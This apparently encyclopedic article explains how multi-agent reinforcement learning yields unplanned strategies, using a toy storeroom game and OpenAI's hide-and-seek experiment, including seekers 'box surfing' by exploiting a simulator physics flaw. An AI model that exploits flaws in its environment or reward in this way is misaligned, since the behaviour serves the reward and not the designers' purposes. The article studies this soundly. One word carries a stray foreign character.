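# Unplanned instrumental strategies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

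## Reinforcement learning, self-play and instrumental strategies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn at the same time in a shared environment, as opponents, teammates or a mixture of the two. Designers specify what earns reward but mostly leave the strategies for earning it to the training process, and training sometimes produces strategies that nobody planned. In the best-known case, described in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek received reward only for seeing their opponents or for staying out of sight, and they learned to build forts, climb ramps and ride on boxes. How far designers can anticipate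 such strategies is an open question.

### One agent in a storeroom

In a small invented game, a chute in a storeroom drops one coin at each of ten steps, and a coin that nobody picks up at once rolls away for good. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions; the word does not imply intentions. At each step the agent observes the room and then either takes the coin, which earns a reward of 1, or does something else, which earns 0. One complete play of the game is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule by which it chooses actions. Textbooks write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In current systems a neural network usually computes the policy, and training changes the network's weights.

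Training aims to raise the reward over the whole episode. The usual measure is the *discounted return*, which counts later rewards for less than earlier ones:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that takes all ten coins has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots + 0.9^9$, or about 6.51.

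The reward measures how well the agent did but doesn't specify what it should have done instead. The agent therefore has to try different actions, including some that look worse than its current habit, and the training algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high returns more likely. Because no one shows the agent a solution, it can settle on one that no one had in mind.

### An act that earns nothing and raises the return

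A modified version of the environment adds a thief and a door with a bolt. If the door is unbolted, the thief enters at the fourth step and takes every coin from then on. The agent can bolt the door only on the first step, and doing so means missing the first coin. The reward is still 1 for each coin, with none for any action involving the door.

An agent that ignores the bolt gets three coins, for a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. An agent that slides the bolt gives up the first coin and takes the other nine, for a return of about 5.51. Training that works will therefore tend to produce an agent that bolts the door. Bolting the door is an *instrumental strategy*, meaning behaviour that earns no reward itself but that the agent learns because it leads to reward. The bolted door is a *subgoal* in the sense that it is an intermediate state the agent brings about to get reward. The arithmetic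 does not show whether anything inside the network represents that state as something to aim for.

The agent can learn to bolt the door without understanding that this keeps thieves out. Early in training it acts mostly at random, so it slides the bolt in some episodes, and those episodes offer more coins. Most modern systems also train a *value function*, a network that predicts future reward from the present situation, which makes this learning much faster. For an agent that takes every coin it can, the expected return at the second step is about 6.13 behind a bolted door and 1.90 behind an open one. Once the value function has learned that difference, the algorithm can credit sliding the bolt one step after the agent does it, without waiting for the coins.

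The result also depends on the discount rate, $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, bolting the door yields a return of about 1.00 and leaving it open yields 1.75, so the agent should leave it open. Bolting becomes the better choice when $\gamma$ rises above about 0.69. The rules of the room and the reward are therefore not enough to predict which behaviour training would favour.

Designers deliberately reward the goal and not the means of reaching it. The standard advice is to reward a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces or holding the centre, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to capture pieces and lose games. Reinforcement learning therefore ordinarily produces instrumental strategies, which in chess include nearly everything a good program does before checkmate.

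### When the thief learns too

So far the thief has been part of the furniture. Suppose instead that it is a second agent, which earns reward for each coin it takes and a small fixed reward if it spends the episode elsewhere. The first agent, the keeper, now faces these returns at $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Keeper's first move | Thief comes | Thief stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Slides the bolt | 5.51 | 5.51 |
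| Takes the coin | 2.71 | 6.51 |

The keeper's best first move now depends on how often the thief comes. Bolting is better only if the thief comes in more than about 26% of episodes. The thief's best behaviour likewise depends on how often it finds the door open. Each agent's best policy therefore shifts as the other learns. From the keeper's side, the environment appears to change even though the rules stay the same, which researchers call non-stationarity. The usual proofs that single-agent learning settles on a good policy assume a fixed environment, so they no longer apply.

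In *self-play*, agents train against copies or earlier versions of themselves. In the simplest form, the players' roles are symmetric and one policy plays both sides. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a symmetric zero-sum game needs only a function that converts the position to the other player's point of view, and ordinary single-agent methods can then train the policy. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned this way, and researchers now also apply self-play to language models. Baker and colleagues used one set of network weights for all their hide-and-seek agents, even though hiders and seekers have different roles.

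Self-play is attractive because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why that matters. Against a far weaker opponent, the learner already wins almost every game, so small changes to its policy hardly alter the result and the training signal disappears. A sequence of ever stronger opponents preserves the signal. It also means that the designer no longer specifies the problem, because each version of the policy becomes the opponent that the next version learns to beat.

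Each round of self-play produces a policy that beats the previous one, but this is progress only if the new policy also beats all the earlier ones, which is guaranteed only if the game is transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this condition formally. If $u(\pi_i, \pi_j) > 0$ means that policy $\pi_i$ beats policy $\pi_j$, the game is transitive when $u(\pi_i, \pi_j) > 0$ and $u(\pi_j, \pi_k) > 0$ always imply $u(\pi_i, \pi_k) > 0$. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, since rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper but rock loses to paper. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between such agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are entirely transitive or entirely cyclic.

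The cyclic part causes problems for self-play. In two strongly cyclic games about dividing limited resources, Balduzzi's group found that plain self-play did much worse than methods that train against a weighted mixture of a population of past policies. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) also reports later policies that began to lose to earlier ones, increasingly so as training went on. In zero-sum games where both players see everything, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. But in poker, where players hide their cards, self-play may oscillate and leave policies that an opponent can easily beat, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

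### Autocurricula, and why they may go nowhere

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this dynamic an autocurriculum and puts it at the centre of a research programme. The paper begins with a lone player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the task into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The paper argues that most research at the time resembled the single-player task. Agents could become only as clever as their environments demanded, and researchers had to build each new environment by hand.

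Other learners can supply an agent with new problems. Leibo and colleagues define a *challenge* as a change in how good one policy is relative to the others, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. An *autocurriculum* is a sequence that the learners generate for one another by changing their behaviour. In an autocurriculum, an agent can arrive at new behaviour while doing what seems best at every step, because the other learners have changed and its old habits have stopped working. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", whereas in the textbook picture an agent explores by deliberately departing from what currently seems best.

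Challenges come either from rivals or from within a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. For example, each user of a common pasture gains by grazing more until the pasture is ruined. The group can punish those who overgraze, but every member would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, which replaces the old dilemma with a new one. Leibo and colleagues suspect that there is no end to such dilemmas.

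They caution that the next challenge may not be a new one. In a game with the structure of rock-paper-scissors, they write, the autocurriculum "endlessly chases its own tail". This can easily happen in the storeroom. When the thief comes often, the keeper learns to bolt the door. The thief's trips then earn nothing, so it learns to stay away. Bolting the door now costs the keeper a coin for no benefit, so the keeper stops, the thief comes back, and the cycle repeats without producing anything new. If the wall has a window and there is a ladder outside, the thief may instead learn to climb in, and the keeper may learn to fetch the ladder before bolting the door, so that each step builds on the one before.

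Forgetting can turn a sequence of the second kind back into a cycle, because a policy that has lost its counter to an old trick is vulnerable to it again. Leibo's group observe that successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied stock of past opponents as well as the latest one. They cite an analysis that found cycles even in Go, among versions of AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor) and Zen (an older Go program). They ask whether autocurricula will generate enough variety and answer "Perhaps not", and they suggest that humans escaped the cycles through an unusually long cultural memory.

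The paper's argument is a hypothesis with illustrations. It reports no experiment of its own and relies heavily on analogies with evolution, but it does give a reason to expect that predicting what agents will learn will be difficult. If strategies repeat in a cycle, a designer can see them all by watching one full cycle, but if they accumulate, a late strategy may be useless until several earlier ones have become common, so the designer has to predict all the強earlier steps to predict it.

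### Unrewarded, unexpected, unwanted

Accounts of surprising agents often conflate the claims that a strategy was unrewarded, unexpected and unwanted. These claims are about different things and need different evidence.

A strategy is *unrewarded* if the reward function has no term for it, which anyone can check by reading the function. In a loose sense, reward still influences everything the agent learns. Researchers who call a behaviour *emergent* usually mean only that it arose in training without anyone specifying or directly rewarding it. The word does not by itself imply surprise.

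Whether a strategy is *unexpected* depends on who was predicting and when. The best evidence is a record of what the designers predicted before training, but few designers keep one. A strategy is *unwanted* if it conflicts with the designers' purposes, which the reward function captures only in part.

A behaviour can be unrewarded, unexpected or unwanted without being all three. The keeper gets no reward for using the bolt, but whoever put it on the door would expect the keeper to use it and might be pleased. AlphaZero's sacrifices of pieces for positional advantage surprised human players, as Leibo and colleagues note, but they were not unwanted, and professional players began to learn from them. A chess program that loses games because its designer awarded points for captures does something unwanted that the reward directly encouraged. Baker and colleagues gave their agents a penalty of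 10 for straying too far outside the play area, so they knew about this unwanted behaviour and discouraged it.

"Unexpected" also covers two kinds of ignorance. An *affordance* is something the environment's rules allow an agent to do, whether or not the designer knows it. A designer may know every affordance and still fail to see how an agent will combine them, as a person who knows the rules of chess can fail to see a mate in six. Or the designer may not know that an affordance exists, because it is a side effect of how someone wrote the simulator. A strategy that depends on an affordance the designer did not intend is an *exploit*. Thinking harder about strategy might fix the first kind of ignorance, but it is little help with the second, and the designer has to test the simulator or watch what the agents do with it.

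How well designers can foresee the means an agent will use depends on what information they have. In the storeroom example, they can work out by hand that the agent will use the bolt, given a complete list of affordances, the discount rate and a fair estimate of how often the thief will come. In a physics simulator with several learning agents, they have no such list, and they would have to estimate the behavior of other agents whose policies do not exist yet. Some theorists hold that designers can still foresee some means, because a few, such as gaining resources or keeping one's options open, serve almost any goal.

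## The hide-and-seek experiment and its six strategies

Baker and colleagues built their game at OpenAI and presented the results at ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers had trained agents to use tools by rewarding them for it. Baker's group wanted to see whether competition alone could produce tool use. They let the agents play several hundred million games.

### The rules

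The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how solid bodies move and collide. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, as well as walls and rooms that the agents can't move. The layout is random and changes with each game, so the agents can't rely on memorising one good hiding place.

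A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody receives any reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite. The only other reward term is the penalty of 10 for straying outside an 18-metre square.

The whole team shares the result, so a hider in a perfect shelter still loses a point at every step in which a teammate is visible to a seeker.

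The agents' bodies are spheres, although the researchers drew them as smiling cartoon figures for the videos. An agent receives the position, velocity and size of the things around it as a list of numbers, not as pictures. The list leaves out anything behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent. Thirty range sensors, spaced evenly around the body, measure the distance to nearby surfaces. The agent also receives each player's team and the time left in the preparation phase.

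At each step an agent can do three things at once:

- *Move*: the agent applies a horizontal force to itself, and a twist to turn.
- *Grab*: the agent binds itself to the closest object for as long as it keeps this action switched on.
- *Lock*: the agent fixes an object where it stands. Only agents on the same team can unlock it again.

Agents can grab or lock only objects that are close by and in front of them. Seekers can't undo a hider's lock, so a locked box is as immovable to them as a wall.

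OpenAI stresses in its summary of the project that the agents had no explicit incentive to touch anything. That is true of the reward function, but two of the three actions can only be used on objects. The designers didn't reward fort building, but they deliberately supplied what it required: boxes, a way to carry them, and a way to fix them in place that the other team can't reverse.

### How the agents trained

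Baker and colleagues trained a policy network and a value network side by side. The policy network first converts each visible box, ramp and agent into a short list of numbers. It then uses attention to weigh these items by their relevance to one another, and passes the result to a memory component that carries information from one step to the next. The default model has 1.6 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models.

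Each agent runs its own copy of the shared policy, with its own observations and memory. The observations include whether the agent is a hider or a seeker, so the same network can learn to behave differently in the two roles. Training with separate weights for each agent also led to all six strategies, but took more games. The agents cannot send each other messages, so any teamwork has to come from watching what the others do.

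In each training cycle, many processors play the game with the current weights and record what happens. They split the record into windows of 160 steps and then into chunks of 10, and they collect 320,000 chunks in a buffer. The training program then makes 60 small adjustments to the weights, each computed from 64,000 chunks, and the next cycle starts with the adjusted weights. The program discards each chunk after at most four rounds of adjustment, so the policy always learns from games played by a very recent version of itself. The paper does not describe a pool of older opponents, which Leibo's group recommended as a guard against forgetting.

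The adjustments follow Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For each action in the record, the program estimates the *advantage* $\hat A_t$, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits how far one round of adjustment can go. It maximizes

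$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\ell_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\ell_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\ell_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2 in this experiment. Suppose the old policy grabbed a box 10% of the time in some situation, and grabbing it turned out well. Raising the probability to 12% increases $L$. Raising it further adds nothing, so the algorithm has no reason to do so until it has new games to learn from. A single lucky game therefore can't do much to the policy, and a new strategy has to pay off many times before it becomes a habit.

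The training settings also include a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions random, a common way to stop a policy from settling too early. The bonus applies equally to all actions, so it doesn't favour boxes or ramps. Baker's group write that the agents had no direct incentive to explore, which is right about the game's reward, but the full training objective does mildly encourage variety.

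### How reward reaches a box

A hider that drags a box into a doorway at step 50 gets no reward at the time. The first reward comes 47 steps later, at step 97. The hider can learn to block doorways only if the training program connects that reward with the earlier action.

Discounting is only a small obstacle to preparation. Baker's group set $\gamma$ to 0.998, and $0.998^{47}$ is about 0.91, so a reward 47 steps away keeps about 91% of its weight. Even the last reward of the game, 190 steps after the box moved, keeps about 68%. In the storeroom example, the agent bolted the door only if $\gamma$ was high enough, and here it is high enough for almost any preparation that works.

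The harder part is estimating the advantage. Whether the hiders end up out of sight depends on hundreds of other actions by several agents, and most of them have nothing to do with the box at step 50. If the program simply added up all the later rewards, this noise would swamp the effect of any one action. Baker's group used a method called Generalized Advantage Estimation, which combines the observed rewards with the value function's predictions:

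$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the value function's prediction at step $t$. The term $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse a single step turned out than predicted. It equals the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the new situation, minus the prediction for the old one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards. Lower values put more weight on the value function's predictions.

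With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a reward that arrives $k$ steps after an action enters the estimate directly with a weight of $(0.998 \times 0.95)^k$, or about $0.948^k$. This weight falls to about a third of its starting size after 19 steps and to about 0.08 after 47. The reward at step 97 should have a weight of 0.91 in judging the action at step 50, but its direct weight is only about 0.08. The value function has to supply the rest, which is about nine-tenths of the total.

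It can do this because its prediction changes as soon as the doorway is blocked. Suppose, with invented odds, that the hiders stay out of sight on half of the 144 rewarded steps if the doorway is open and on three-quarters if it is blocked. With the doorway open, gains and losses cancel, so the expected return is 0. With it blocked, the expected reward is 0.5 per step, and the return, discounted back to step 50, is about 57. If the value function has learned this difference, $\delta_{50}$ is about 57 even though the reward at that step is 0, so the program credits the action at once, as with the bolt in the storeroom.

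The value function has to learn the difference first, and it does so backwards in time. It soon learns that hiders behind a closed barrier at step 96 are about to earn reward. It then learns to assign a higher value to a nearly closed barrier at step 80, and later to a box on its way to the doorway at step 50. Until then, an early move of a box gets hardly any credit, even in games where it decides the outcome.

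Baker's group made the value function's predictions easier by giving it the position of every object and agent. The value function is used only in training, while the policy that plays the game relies on what each agent can observe. A hider inside a fort can't see whether a seeker is dragging a ramp towards the wall. Because the value function receives the ramp's position, it can predict the coming loss and trace it to the moment when the hiders left the ramp loose. When the researchers repeated the run without this extra information, the agents did not learn to defend against ramps with the same amount of compute.

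The program trains the memory component on even shorter stretches, of only 10 steps, so no single adjustment covers the building of a whole fort. It assembles long plans from short pieces, which the value function's predictions connect. The policy could learn this way with or without a representation of the finished fort.

### When each strategy appeared

The researchers identified six strategies by watching games and by tracking how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many of each they had locked by the end of the preparation phase and by the end of the game. The published curves average three independent training runs.

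Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives a date for the last strategy, which the paper leaves undated in its main account. The other dates in this table come from the paper:

| Strategy | Team | Games played so far | Games since the previous strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | – |
| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million | 25 million |
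| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million | 75 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million | 10 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million | 270 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | About 458 million | 78 million |

These are round numbers. Quanta Magazine reports that box surfing emerged after almost 390 million games. The paper also measures how training speed depends on scale, and in that measurement the default model took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps of play, to reach ramp defence. The paper doesn't explain why this is more than the 110 million games in its narrative.

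The same measurement gives a time of 34 hours, or just under 4 million games an hour. At that rate, 458 million games would take a little less than five days. This fits the account of Bowen Baker, the project's lead researcher. According to Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Baker said the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel. Each game therefore took about three and a half seconds.

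### From running to ramps

At first the agents move almost at random. Seekers then learn from the reward alone to chase hiders, and hiders learn to run away or put walls and loose objects between themselves and the seekers. Quanta Magazine calls this a sort of pre-tool phase.

Running works poorly against competent seekers, because a hider must repeatedly escape the view of up to three seekers, and the whole team is penalized if any hider is seen. A closed shelter keeps hiders out of view for the rest of the game. After about 25 million games, hiders start to push boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and lock them. In a sample game described step by step in the paper, the hiders enclose themselves behind three boxes before the seekers can move, and the seekers never get in.

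The hiders could have learned to build forts through many small improvements, each earning a little more reward than the last, though the paper doesn't trace how the first forts came about. A single box between a hider and a seeker blocks the view for a few steps, which earns a few points. A locked box keeps blocking it, and two boxes cover more directions than one.

While the hiders are in a fort, the seekers lose a point at every step, and chasing no longer helps. But the forts have no roof, and after another 75 million games the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the wall, climb it and jump inside. A team that gets over the wall 60 steps after its release and keeps the hiders in view from then on ends the game with 24 points instead of −144.

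The difficulty of exploration may explain why ramp use took three times as long to emerge as fort building. Baker's group describe tool use as a hard exploration problem because only a very specific set of actions leads to more reward, and this seems especially true of ramps. A ramp that stops a metre short of the wall or faces the wrong way is useless. The seeker has to grab the ramp, drag it to the right place, let go, climb it and drop down on the far side, and the reward stays at −1 until it has done all of this. Random behaviour has to produce the whole sequence a number of times before the value function can help.

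About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to counter the seekers' use of ramps. During the preparation phase, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, locked them there, and then built the fort a safe distance away. The hiders already knew how to move and lock boxes, and ramps can be moved and locked in the same way. The shared weights may also have helped, since the same network plays both roles and had already learned to drag ramps as a seeker, but the paper doesn't test this.

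In the sample game for this stage, the hiders deal with the ramps before they build the fort. Locking a ramp earns no reward and doesn't block anyone's view. It only stops the seekers from using the ramp a hundred steps later. So this is one step further removed from the reward than building the fort, and it would have been a waste of time in the first 100 million games, before seekers used ramps at all.

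### How a seeker rides a box

No new strategy appeared for the next 270 million games. Baker's group had thought ramp defence was the last one. Then the seekers learned to get into the forts again, even though the ramps were still locked at the edge of the arena.

The paper's sample game has one hider and one seeker. The hider locks both ramps in place and shuts itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. Once the preparation phase is over, the seeker takes these steps:

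1. It grabs a loose square box and drags it next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and jumps from there onto the top of the box.
3. It grabs the box underneath it and applies a force to itself in the direction of the fort. The box slides across the floor with the seeker on top.
4. At the edge of the fort it jumps down inside.

The researchers called this *box surfing*. It works because of how the simulator handles movement. In the real world, a person standing on a crate can't slide it across a room by pulling at it, because their feet push it equally hard in the opposite direction. They have to push against something outside the crate, such as the floor.

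The move action applies an outside force directly to the agent's body, so the agent can move without pushing against anything, even when it is off the ground. The grab action binds the agent to a box. An agent on top of a box can therefore grab it and use the move action to move both itself and the box.

On flat ground this looks normal, because an agent that pushes itself along the floor looks much like one that walks. The difference shows only when an agent stands on a movable object while holding on to it, which rarely happens by accident. Quanta Magazine reports that the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so the seekers still needed the ramps. Locking a ramp fixes its position but leaves the slope usable. The hiders' defence had relied on the ramps being too far from the fort to matter, but a seeker could use a distant ramp to climb onto a box and then surf the box to the fort.

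Quanta Magazine notes that a seeker on a box can also see over walls as it moves around, and seeing a hider is all that the reward requires. This may have made surfing easier to discover than the full sequence suggests. A seeker that only climbed onto a box might already have seen a hider, which would have given the training program something to reinforce before any seeker had ridden all the way to a fort.

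Surfing is an exploit in the sense used earlier. OpenAI wrote in its summary that the six strategies include some that "we did not know our environment supported". Baker's group list surfing among the ways agents took advantage of small inaccuracies in the environment's design, and in the same passage they call for methods of building environments without such unwanted behaviour. They also count surfing as the fifth stage of the progression they set out to demonstrate. Both descriptions are fair, because the movement rule was a flaw and the seekers learned to exploit it in response to what the hiders had done.

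Someone had to watch the games to discover surfing, because the object statistics show only a slight rise in box movement during the main part of the game when surfing appears. The statistics record how far a box moved, but not which way it went or who was standing on it.

The long gap before surfing also makes it hard to find such strategies by waiting for them. A researcher who ran the experiment for twice as long as it took to reach ramp defence would have stopped at about 220 million games, before surfing appeared, and would reasonably have concluded that the agents had finished learning.

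### Locking everything

The hiders' last strategy extends their previous one by locking every box, since seekers can use any that is loose. By about 458 million games, according to Quanta Magazine, hiders had learned to lock the boxes before the seekers could move. In the paper's sample game, they lock every ramp and box during the preparation phase and use three of the boxes to form a fort around themselves.

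Hiders have only 96 steps to do this. A game can contain nine boxes and two ramps, which leaves a lone hider fewer than nine steps per object, including the time to reach it. Baker's group found that teams of two hiders lock 25% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider, and teams of three lock 36% more. They take this as evidence that hiders divide the work. They also observed that hiders building a shelter often fetch a box each.

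The figures support a modest version of that claim. Three hiders lock 36% more boxes than one, far short of three times as many. The limited number of boxes may partly explain this, since a lone hider may be able to lock all three when there are only three. But some increase would also appear if each hider locked whatever was nearest and ignored its teammates. The increase does show that the hiders don't get in each other's way enough to cancel out the benefit of a larger team.

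The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, according to a footnote in the paper. The researchers say this is likely because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock all the boxes. Meanwhile, the seekers kept getting better at using whatever was left unlocked.

Reward is therefore a poor guide to whether agents have learned something new. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, both sides can improve a lot while the score stays flat, and a side can learn a useful new skill while its score drops. The hiders' reward, for example, was in a long decline when they learned the most demanding strategy in the experiment.

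The six strategies build on one another, whereas the thief and the keeper in the simple version of the storeroom keep returning to earlier strategies. Hiders who defend against surfing still build forts and lock the ramps. Surfing is pointless against hiders who run, and unnecessary when seekers can drag a loose ramp to the fort, so it became worth learning only after the hiders had learned both to build forts and to lock ramps. However, the paper reports no matches between early and late versions of the policy, so it doesn't show directly that the later agents would beat all the earlier ones.

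When seekers find a use for a kind of object that the hiders have left loose, the hiders learn to use their head start to lock that kind of object before the seekers can move. This pattern repeats until no loose objects remain. Baker and colleagues say that the range of strategies in this environment is bounded and will probably not go beyond these six unless somebody extends the game.

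## What changes when the rules, the scale or the method change

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on altered versions of the game, and most of the alterations changed how far the agents progressed. In some versions the hiders never built a fort, and in one the agents found a strategy the researchers had not expected. Other groups have written their own hide-and-seek games with different agent bodies, different rewards and, in one case, a different learning method.

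### Walls, teams and variety

Baker's group tested what the random variety of the main game contributes by *ablation*, which means repeating an experiment with one component removed or altered. They took away one source of variety after another and counted how many of the six stages still appeared:

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
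| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 (boxes as shields) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 (boxes as shields) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

One hider, one seeker and seven unvarying boxes were enough to produce all six stages when the walls were random, so the full sequence, including box surfing, doesn't need teams. Without walls, teams of one to three got as far as ramp defence, and one against one produced only two stages. In two of those small versions, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building a fort.

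The researchers conclude that variety helps agents discover tools, even though it gives them more kinds of game to master. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that some random layouts are easy. A hider that starts in a small room, with one doorway and a box beside it, can make a shelter by chance, and training can then extend this behavior to harder layouts.

But removing the walls both reduces variety and takes away structures hiders can use for shelter, since in an open arena they have to enclose themselves on every side. A version with the same walls in every game would separate the two explanations, but the table doesn't include one. The closest is a simpler arena that the group built for illustration, with fixed interior walls, a single corner room with one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp. Agents there went through the first four stages, the same number as mixed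 teams without walls, so this doesn't settle the question.

In the simpler arena, agents can lock boxes but not ramps, so the hiders could not use their defence from the main game, where they locked the ramps at the far edge. Instead, they dragged the ramp into the room during the preparation phase and then closed the doors with the boxes. In one sample game, one hider fetched the ramp while the other pulled a box out of a corner and passed it to its teammate. A prediction that the hiders would keep the ramp away from the seekers would have been right in both arenas, while a prediction that they would lock it would have been right only in the main game.

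Baker and colleagues found that smaller details affected how quickly the agents learned, including the minimum number of elongated boxes and how locks worked. Giving each agent its own lock instead of a shared team lock could drastically increase the amount of play they needed. This seems hard to predict from the rules.

The counts in the table call for some caution because the paper doesn't state how long each version trained or how many times the group ran it. In the main game, box surfing appeared 270 million games after ramp defence, so a version that stopped at four stages may have needed more training.

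### A small pilot would have missed it

The default *batch*, the set of records used for each update to the weights, was 64,000 chunks. Halving it barely changed the number of games the agents needed to reach ramp defence, although training took more wall-clock time. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached that stage.

The researchers don't explain this threshold, but noise is a likely cause. The program uses each batch to estimate which actions to make more likely, and averaging over a quarter as many records roughly doubles the random error in that estimate. The error hardly matters for a habit like chasing, which helps in nearly every game. Moving a ramp out of reach helps only when a seeker would otherwise have used it, and the benefit arrives much later, so the added noise can easily hide it.

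The agents also did not reach ramp defence within the same computing budget when the value function lacked information about the whole arena. They still reached it when a simpler way of pooling the information about objects replaced the attention mechanism, with more games but slightly less time.

Training a small version first may not reveal the strategies agents develop at full scale. A pilot with a quarter of the default batch size would have shown no ramp defence, let alone box surfing, and no sign that a larger run would go further.

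### Food inside the fort

Baker's group also gave the agents other sources of reward. In one variant, five food pellets lie close together near the middle of the room, and each can give the hiders 1 point per step. A hider can eat only if the preparation phase is over, a pellet is close and visible, and all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight. The researchers wanted to see whether the food would change where hiders build.

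In a version of hide-and-seek that included food, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, build a fort around the food and eat inside it. The amount they ate changed as the two teams learned new strategies. It fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose once the hiders could build stable forts, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps. The hiders were not rewarded for building around the food, but anyone who knew that hiders build forts could have predicted it.

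A second variant makes the food move. When a hider comes close to the only pellet, the pellet disappears and another appears somewhere else within a central square. A small fort no longer works, because the next pellet may appear outside it. To keep eating, three hiders with eight elongated boxes have to enclose the whole square in an otherwise empty arena. Whether they learned to do so depended on its size:

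| Side of the square, relative to the arena | Share of the arena's area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.8% | Large fort after about 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 4.0% | Large fort after about 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | Small fort, food ignored |

Going from a sixth to a fifth lengthens the fort's perimeter by only 20%, but training took three times as long. After another increase of about the same size, the hiders settled on protecting themselves and leaving the food alone.

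The large fort doesn't hide anyone until it is complete, and moving boxes out to a wide ring uses up time in which the hiders could have closed a small one. The small fort works reliably, so the hiders have little incentive to abandon it for a strategy that has so far failed. The reward for food was the same in all three versions. A designer who correctly worked out the best strategy from the reward function would still have been wrong about the third version, because training didn't find that strategy.

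### The seekers in the corner

The third food game drops hiding. Fifty pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two-thirds as long as the arena's. Each pellet a seeker collects gives every seeker 3 points and takes 3 from every hider. The arena has an outer wall and contains three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes. A game lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move during the first 100, the preparation phase, and they can't move during the last 60, so whatever they have built has to protect the food without them. The designers added a penalty of 1 for hiders that come too close to the wall after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food.

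Baker and colleagues wrote that they wanted the hiders to build large, complex structures and expected a big fort covering as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never built one. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to use the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner of the arena and wall them in with boxes. They used two boxes to make the enclosure more secure.

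If one sample is one step of play, 70 billion samples is about 350 million games, close to the 380 million it took for box surfing to appear in the main game.

The hiders also divided the work. While two of them pushed the seekers, the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider fetched a box and began to close the trap, leaving the other two a way out. The researchers described the behaviour as "completely surprising to us".

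In hindsight the strategy is obviously good. The food covers about 44% of the arena, and a fort around all of it would need a perimeter nearly three times as long as one side of the arena. A trap in a corner needs only a short barrier, because the arena's walls form the other sides. The designers seem to have overlooked that a seeker that can't act is still a solid body that others can push. Unlike box surfing, the strategy didn't rely on an error in the physics. The designers knew every rule that the hiders used, but they had pictured the task as protecting the food, when it could equally well be treated as confining the seekers.

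They then varied the penalty for approaching the wall:

| Penalty near the wall | Samples until the trap appeared | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the corner with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the trap closed |
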